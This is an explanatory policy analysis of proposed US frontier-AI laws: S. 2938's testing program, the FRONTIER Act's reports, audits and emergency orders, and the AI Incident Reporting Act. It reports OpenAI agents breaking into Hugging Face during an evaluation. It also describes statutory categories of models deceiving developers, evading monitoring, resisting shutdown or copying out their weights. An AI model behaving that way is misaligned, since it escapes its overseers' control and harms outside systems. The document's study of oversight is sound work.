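
The fine for refusing to participate, withholding materials or deploying without complying is at least $1 million for each day of the violation. That amount was the maximum in S. 5616, but Hawley and Blumenthal made it the minimum and set no upper limit. Their bill includes no prison sentence. A developer that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million, even if it released nothing, because refusing a request is itself a violation.

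### The testing program and the plan for permanent oversight

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its testers would try to measure how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use by an enemy as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, deceiving the people in charge of the system, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. It also includes attempts at any of these.

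Some of the definitions are very broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system acts against its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200 would seem to qualify. The definition only guides the testing, and officials could ignore trivial cases, but its breadth would be a serious flaw in a law that required companies to report every incident.

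The program would have to use red teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Its methods would have to be at least as good as the "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that people were expected to use in practice. Where feasible, it would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks found.

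Blumenthal said the program would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI while avoiding many of the pitfalls. The bill does not require the department to publish anything. The department would send its reports to the developers and to Congress, and the bill drops the public database proposed in 2023.

The bill also drops the requirement that developers have an incident-reporting program. The Secretary could probably request records of past accidents, but a company would not have to volunteer them. Biometric Update cites Daniel Ho of Stanford, who argues that testing before deployment "is not enough" and that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. His point applies strongly to this bill because developers keep changing a model after release and customers connect it to new tools, so the results of earlier tests soon become out of date.

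Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the test results, and would update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements". It would also have to outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight might need. Hawley and Blumenthal had earlier proposed licences, but this bill left them for the Energy Department to study. If the department used all 90 days to set up the program, its first plan would be based on at most nine months of testing.

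The program would also propose options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence" if it seemed likely to arise. The bill defines this as AI that can work on its own for long periods, equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks, and could change itself in ways that might escape human control. The options could include nationalization. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) found this ominous, while MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) took it as proof that the senators were serious. The department could only describe nationalization as an option, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

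The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not specify what would then happen to the ban on deployment. Presumably the ban would no longer apply, because no one could violate a duty to participate in a program that had ended.

### Is it a licence in effect?

S. 2938 contains no safety criteria, sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to approve or refuse a model. A company that had participated and answered every request could release a model the day after it failed every test. S. 5616 would have let an under secretary ban such a model. Journalists nonetheless described S. 2938 as an approval system. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason also wrote of "testing and approval".

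The argument that the bill nonetheless creates a licence depends on the word "participate", which the bill does not define. If it means completing the whole evaluation, the department controls when a model can be released, because it decides when testing ends and has no deadline. It could also keep asking for more material. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted in Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledged that the bill did not authorise the department to regulate developers, but considered it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one.

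As written, S. 2938 requires developers to disclose information and undergo testing, with a ban on release as one of the punishments. Ball's description is too strong, because a bad test result has no legal consequence under the bill. His worry about delay is well founded, but the sponsors could largely address it by defining participation and giving the department a fixed number of days. Conversely, if the department had no staff to run tests or send requests, developers could comply by doing almost nothing, and the government would learn very little.

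### Does it reach a model before training ends?

MIRI supports the bill but criticised it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. The bill does not require automatic disclosure at either point, but it is less clear what the Secretary could request.

A person becomes a covered developer by taking steps to start a training run, and the duty to provide materials does not depend on deployment. The Secretary could therefore argue that requests for materials can begin on the first day of a run. A company could reply that an advanced system is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so none exists until the run passes that figure. That reading would give the words about initiating a training run very little effect, and courts usually try to give effect to every phrase in a statute. It would also only delay the request, because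 the system would fit the definition once the run passed 10^26 operations, even if the developer meant to train it for another month.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers purely internal models, because the developer must intend the system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company might claim that a research model it uses only internally is not for commerce. That argument would be weak if the company used the model to build products it sells across the country, but rejecting it could still require a court ruling. Meanwhile, the department would have to find these models itself.

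### Objections to the bill

If the department collected weights from every leading developer, it would hold copies of the most valuable models in the country, and a single theft could expose all of them. The bill has no rules on how to store the material, who may see it or when to destroy it. Coyle adds that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing the information on its own initiative or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Release under that act is a less serious danger than theft, because the act already exempts trade secrets and classified information. Neither sponsor addressed the risk of theft in his launch statement.

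Supporters can point out that the Energy Department already guards nuclear secrets and that the bill provides for classified testing. They can add that the materials "may include" weights, so the Secretary could choose to test a model on the developer's own machines. It would be safer to write that choice into the law. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill of July 2026, partly does this. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California proposed a similar seven-year program at the same department, but only for nuclear risks and only for companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. Those companies would have to give testers "secure access" and technical information, and the bill protects their trade secrets.

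Reason's main complaint was that developers would spend time and money making their tools safe for the government when they could be keeping America ahead in AI. Hawley replied that national security, civil liberties and workers should not "take a back seat to AI". MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. MIRI went further and counted the cost as a benefit, because the bill would set a precedent for imposing at least small costs on AI development when necessary. That argument will reassure people who share MIRI's fears, but it also confirms opponents' suspicions about where such laws lead. The bill does not limit how long it could delay developers, so nobody can say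 how long the delay would be.

The sponsors also provided no new money, as Coyle noted. S. 5616 had authorised $50 million for its office. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would have to hire expert attackers and run the world's largest models from its existing budget, or wait for Congress to fund the program separately. The annual plan could recommend more funds, but the department would have to build the program first. A shortage of money would also make the delays worse if developers had to wait for overworked testers before releasing anything.

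Developers of open models have little reason to fear that the government will leak weights they are about to publish. Testing before release is also more useful for open models than for others, because no one can recall the copies afterwards. But a university group that downloaded a model above the threshold, changed it substantially and posted the result would have the same duties and face the same minimum fine as the original developer. The bill has no exemption for small or non-commercial groups, and it does not specify when a violation ends after an open release. If a violation lasts as long as copies are in circulation, the fine would never stop. The sponsors could fix both problems without exempting the original release, for example by covering only those who add a large amount of training.

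### The push for a vote in 2026

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the Commerce Committee, became the bill's third backer in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported her addition and suggested that her position might be enough to get the bill considered in that committee. But a June 2026 copy of Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the original referral as the latest action.

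In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and code. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the 2025 text of their bill, which they had not revised to meet the objections. In their letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump was dismissing the dangers as a hoax.

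Some likely supporters of the bill now wanted more than it offered. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government safety standards and for independent evaluation both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. S. 2938 would require evaluation, but it sets no standards and does not clearly require anything before internal use.

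Hawley turned to lawsuits and prosecutions. At a hearing on 30 September, he said that AI agents are products and that their makers should pay for the harm the agents do. He also attacked AI executives who wanted a role in writing the rules, and answered their proposals with "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. At the same hearing, Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge with AI companies. He said the companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

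The next day, Hawley had a new bill with Chris Murphy, Connecticut's other Democratic senator, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes this AI Agent Accountability Act as an extension of the main federal law against hacking. A developer could face criminal charges and civil claims if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable.

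The 2023 framework had included company liability for harm as well as the licence. Liability works better with testing. A prosecutor under the new bill would have to show what a developer knew or should have known about its agent, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's own files. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would have given the developer a formal report on the agent's risks, so the developer could hardly claim that it didn't know about them.

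## What would the FRONTIER Act of 2026 require?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would rely mostly on reports from developers and checks by private auditors, whereas S. 2938 would have a government department test AI models. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it released the model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Bigger companies would also have to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and register with the department. The biggest would have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions were adequate. No one would need permission to train or release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop in an emergency.

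### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that AI policy will last only if both parties write it. Two more Republicans and two Democrats also backed the draft, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the same four among the bill's sponsors. The draft also covered schools, jobs, fraud and research, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* considers the draft's rules on frontier models the most important part for many developers.

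The draft gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI already works voluntarily with several leading developers, but Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. The draft would have established CAISI in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI could have paid technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. It would also have received incident reports and licensed the private assessors, which the draft called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

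The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, gives these jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and does not mention CAISI. It would require companies to send in reports but authorises no money for this official or for staff to read them, and it leaves out the special pay. Large developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The sponsors had by then split the June package into separate bills, so money for CAISI could still pass in another one.

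The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write binding minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, whereas the draft's summary describes CAISI's guidelines as voluntary.

| | Draft, June 2026 | H.R. 9925, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years | New Under Secretary, with no money authorised |
| Size test | Revenue above $500 million | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
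| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at imminent risk |
| Licensed assessors | For all large developers | For very large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |

The sponsors also added emergency orders, which do not appear in their summary of the draft. They replaced the draft's three-year preemption of state laws on AI development with a narrower clause that has no end date. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft's transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years. But the sponsors' summary applies that limit only to preemption, and nothing in H.R. 9925 expires.

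### Three sizes of developer

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the fine-tuning that Heim and Koessler would have left out and reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards good answers.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

- A frontier developer has trained a frontier model or started to train one, whatever the company's size.
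- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months, so a company could pass the first revenue test with an average of less than $17 million a year. The $1 billion spending test is harder to meet. The two tests would bring in well-funded startups with few customers, which the draft's test of $500 million in annual revenue would have missed. But a company has to pass both, so a laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

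Affiliated companies count together, which should stop a rich parent from placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. However, the bill defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix it.

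Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
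- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This goes beyond the weapons and cyber risks in S. 5616. It would also satisfy part of MIRI's complaint about the 2024 framework, because a model that escapes control counts even if nobody misused it. It is much narrower than the list of adverse incidents in S. 2938, which included damage to civil liberties and labour markets. Harm that builds up over many small incidents does not count, nor does a fall in a company's share value.

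### The report on each new model

A frontier developer would have to publish a report on its website before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended use, and any restrictions on that use. It would also have to give the results of any catastrophic risk assessments under the developer's safety plan and explain how far outside assessors took part.

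The *Section-by-Section Summary* of H.R. 9925 from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the report would describe the model's capabilities. But the bill does not list capabilities among the report's required contents, so readers would learn about them only through the risk assessments. Small developers might not publish even those, because the bill requires assessments made under a safety plan, which only large developers must have. A small developer with a very capable model could comply by publishing a page about languages, file types and intended uses.

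A developer could publish the report at the moment of release, so officials would have no time to act on it. A developer would not have to publish a report if it only released the model to outside testers or used it inside the company. It could not knowingly mislead readers, but it would have a defence for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### Incident reports

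All frontier developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The bill names four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

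The report would have to include the date of the incident, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation and would have to review every report from a developer.

If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent risk, so a company could argue that telling law enforcement replaced its report to the Under Secretary, though the sponsors probably meant it as an extra duty. If companies did this, the office responsible for AI security might not hear directly about the most dangerous incidents. The sponsors could prevent this by explicitly requiring both reports.

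The bill was introduced days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that this was exactly the sort of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors". But OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill. The best argument for requiring a report is that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but the bill does not define loss of control. OpenAI said the incident took place during an evaluation that prompts models "to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The company might have replied that the agents were following the test's instructions, even though it had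 not told them to attack another company. A definition that covered any model acting outside its authorised environment would settle the question.

Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially. Reports from employees would be the most useful, because employees may be outsiders' only source on an incident the company has decided to keep quiet. The June draft would have entitled an employee who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay, but H.R. 9925 does not protect employees from retaliation.

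From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly report that combines the details of incidents and omits the companies' names.

### Safety plans and audits for large developers

Large developers would have to write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risk. It would explain how the company decides what level of capability is dangerous, tests its models against that level, and uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also explain how the company secures model weights, responds to incidents, and uses outside assessors. The first plans would be due a year after enactment or 90 days after a company qualified as a large developer, whichever was later.

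The company would have to comply with its own plan, but it could change the plan. For a significant change, it would need only to publish a justification within 30 days. A developer falling behind a competitor could weaken its promises and explain why afterwards, as long as it still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. The plan's protections would therefore depend largely on how demanding those requirements are, and the bill lists only the subjects they must address.

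That list does not include keeping a model inside its test environment. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containment after the Hugging Face breach, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The cybersecurity item would require a company to explain how it stops people from stealing or altering its weights, but it would not have covered agents that attacked another company's systems while their own weights stayed in place.

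Once a year, a large developer would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed its plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the necessary records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and take no copies. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

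These auditors would not need a licence and would check only compliance, so a company that kept every promise in a weak plan would pass. Still, the audit would test whether the people training and releasing the models do what the published plan says, which outsiders cannot now observe.

### Risks from internal use

Every three months, a large developer would have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The two could agree on another reasonable schedule. S. 5616 did not clearly cover internal use, and S. 2938 does not either, so this requirement is one of the bill's most useful additions.

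The company would make the assessment itself. The bill sets no minimum contents for the summary, so the company would not have to name each model, describe what the model is allowed to do or attach test results. A developer could also start using a new model the day after filing and not mention it for three months. An official who wanted better information would have to get it through regulations on the format of reports or, for the very largest companies, through an IVO.

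### Registration

A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement would have to give:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- its main address and each of its offices in the United States;
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years;
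- for a publicly traded company, everyone who owns at least 50% of it;
- three people to contact, the first of whom would answer inquiries about the law.

The required disclosures do not include training compute, model names, training dates, data centre locations or chip counts. By registering, a company would reveal that it had trained or begun training at least one model above 10^26 operations, but not how many. Biden's order had required reports on both planned training and large computing clusters. The ownership rules would be more useful for finding foreign investors in private AI companies than for tracking model development.

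The Under Secretary could not refuse a complete registration statement, although the ban on unregistered development resembles a licensing requirement. A company would have to renew its statement every year, and sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model changed owners. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered developers.

### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

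A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether its safety plan and practices were good enough. The IVO would examine both released models and internal use. It would choose how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The bill includes no step for the company to ask the IVO to soften its findings before the Under Secretary sees them.

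After a report, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it was doing about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would send the Under Secretary its safety plan, the main findings and the IVO's opinion. If the IVO later learned that a finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

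IVOs would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company would meet it if its precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The standard would allow a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that killed 1,000 people. The expected loss would be ten lives, and a company could argue that the model's medical discoveries would save more than that.

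Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, since a zero-risk standard would forbid every frontier model, but it would be very hard to do. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the company would know the most about the benefits and have the strongest reason to exaggerate them. The people who bear the risk may also receive few of the benefits. The bill leaves these problems to the IVOs, whose methods would need the Under Secretary's approval.

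To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of that plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed met the standard. A strict official might conclude that no current method can ensure this. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting once the first one had a licence and room for a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. Even if an IVO qualified promptly, the first report could arrive two years after enactment, with 180 days for the licensing rules, up to a year to hire an IVO and six months for its work.

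An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and the company had failed to make the recommended corrections. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report doubts. But companies would choose their own IVOs, and an IVO with only a handful of possible clients might worry that a reputation for strictness would drive them away. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the IVOs' independence.

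Victims of a catastrophe would have little recourse against an IVO that had approved the model. The bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also bars IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report, but the fines in that part apply only to developers. The argument for immunity is that few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity would leave the threat of losing a licence as almost the only incentive for IVOs to be honest.

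### Redactions, confidential releases and state access

Before publishing a document, a developer could remove material to protect trade secrets, its safety measures, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe and justify what it removed and send the Under Secretary a full copy. The section on audits is less clear because it conflicts with this rule, requiring companies to send officials the redacted report.

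If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a company had redacted too much from an IVO report, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper. The bill provides no such review for the yearly audits or the reports on new models. It specifically exempts IVO material from Freedom of Information Act requests, but not incident reports. To withhold incident reports, the department would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions for trade secrets and similar information.

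A developer could also postpone its public report if it released a model under confidentiality rules for security reasons. For example, it might give a model with strong hacking skills to a few companies so that they could fix their software first. The developer would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of that limited release, but would publish it only when the model became available without those rules, so a model that always stayed confidential would never have a public report.

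State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, the summaries on internal use, and the findings of auditors and IVOs. They could also sue for penalties, although a federal case over the same violation would block or pause theirs. States could therefore enforce the law if the federal government stopped enforcing it. Sharing the reports would also put sensitive information about the country's most valuable models in as many as 50 more offices. The Under Secretary would write the rules for sending the reports securely.

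### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". These orders could apply to developers of any size. S. 5616 would have let an official block a release, but this power could also stop a training run already under way. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

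An order would normally go through these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and lasts for at most 45 days.
3. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
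4. The Secretary may then issue a final order, with a written finding of the facts and reasons. It lasts for 90 days.
5. The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

The schedule is tight for the government as well. If a company waited until the tenth day to request a hearing and the Secretary took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But renewals are unlimited, so an order could last for years if the Secretary kept finding an imminent risk. A company could ask at any time for the order to be lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

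Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review a final order, and its decision could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The district court could overturn the order if the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. A developer might therefore lose up to 45 days, at great expense, before a judge could assess the evidence. The sponsors evidently thought that a court should not be able to restart a dangerous model while the Secretary was still gathering evidence.

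How often a Secretary could use this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now, even if any disaster would be years away. A Secretary could then act against a model with dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before anyone had tried to misuse it. A company would argue that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and that Congress would not call an order an emergency order if it could be issued at any time. Courts usually follow a statute's definitions but also consider the ordinary meaning of the defined term, so the first case could go either way.

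An order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not get around it by distilling the forbidden model into another one. An order would do little about a model whose weights were already public, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly worked with them, but not unconnected people who have copies.

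Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president would have to act through the Secretary and follow these steps. This would protect companies from sudden or politically motivated orders, but the government would lose any emergency powers it might otherwise have found in older laws.

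### Penalties

A developer that broke the rules on public reports, safety plans, audits or incidents could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. The same maximum would apply to a very large developer that violated its duties on IVOs. S. 2938 sets $1 million a day as the minimum, so a court could be far more lenient under the FRONTIER Act.

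Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Violating an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully violated such an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill does not expressly penalise a very large developer for rejecting an IVO's advice. The developer must explain what it plans to do, and the IVO must give an opinion on the plan, but a developer could meet the deadlines with an inadequate plan. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, so they might fill this gap. Otherwise, officials would know that an IVO considered the precautions inadequate but would have no clear way to respond until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

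### Support, opposition and the November revision

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private verifiers and has promoted it nationwide, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification of frontier AI. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, while competing verifiers can improve their methods. Fathom also identified the gap between advice and emergency, and the change it most wanted was a way for the government to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. This criticism matters more because Fathom is the IVO system's strongest supporter.

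Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counted nine organisations among those Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was not one of them. The June draft had already met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

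The audits were the most intrusive part of the draft for companies. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to open its records, staff and systems to a licensed assessor every six months. An objection that this was too aggressive is weaker against H.R. 9925, which requires only a yearly compliance audit of developers below the top tier. It still has some merit for the largest companies, because an assessor would have access to their secrets all year, though the companies could set narrow security rules and can certainly afford the fees. Saxena reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that outside auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

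Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's view that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The July bill partly addressed this criticism by adding faster incident reports, reports on internal use and the power to halt a model. It did not require a model to pass an outside check before its developer uses or sells it. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step, but wanted something that could become law in the current Congress.

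On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the new version would also widen incident reporting and set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. Under H.R. 9925 as introduced, a company that handed most of its research to AI systems would have to report this only to the extent that its own assessment found a catastrophic risk.

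## Which bills would require reports only when something goes wrong?

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a month before the FRONTIER Act. It would require a developer to report to the government only after its model did something dangerous, or after the developer discovered that it could. The bill would not require registration, safety plans or yearly audits. In July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which combines a similar reporting duty with a power to shut AI systems down. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, along with many routine filings.

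### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on 25 June 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and still had no cosponsors in July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to consult developers and outside experts and set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself sets no compute threshold, so it could cover a small distilled model that a threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude. The Secretary could also revise the thresholds by regulation.

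But no one can apply a capability threshold until someone has measured the model's capabilities, and the bill does not require developers to test their models or to tell Commerce that a model exists. It also defines a covered model as one "designated by the Secretary". If that means Commerce must name each model in a regulation, the developer of a new model could go months without any duty to report. The Secretary could avoid most of these problems by designating whole classes of models and using compute as one of the "other" thresholds.

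The developer of a covered model would have seven days to report after it knew or reasonably believed that one of the following had occurred:

- The model tried to evade human oversight, deceive testers or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems.
- Someone stole or gained access to the weights, or made an attempt with a credible chance of success, or the model itself seemed to be trying to copy them out.
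- The model had capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure.
- The model showed, "when unprompted", that it could materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, with possibly serious results for security or safety.
- The model had capabilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
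- One of these incidents or harms was likely to happen and would have been serious, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it.
- Anything else happened that the Secretary had added by regulation because it related to serious harm.

A company would therefore have to report some alarming test results even if nothing had gone wrong, as well as near misses, which officials can learn from before anyone gets hurt. One weakness is that the list does not include harm itself. If a model mistakenly sent a bad command to a power plant and people died, the developer might not have to report it until the Secretary added accidents of that kind. Another weakness is the word "unprompted". People who use a model for AI research normally tell it what to do, so a company could argue that its model's most impressive research was all prompted and therefore exempt.

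Evasive or deceptive behaviour would not count if all three of these conditions held: a test designed to provoke it was the only cause, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would behave in production. A company therefore could not dismiss a result just because it came from a test. The exemption does not apply to cyber capabilities, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face if Commerce had designated the model.

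Each report would describe the incident or capability, when the developer discovered it, any suspected attacker or failed safeguard, and the possible consequences. The developer would send further reports as it learned more. Commerce would have to set a shorter deadline for reporting anything that posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

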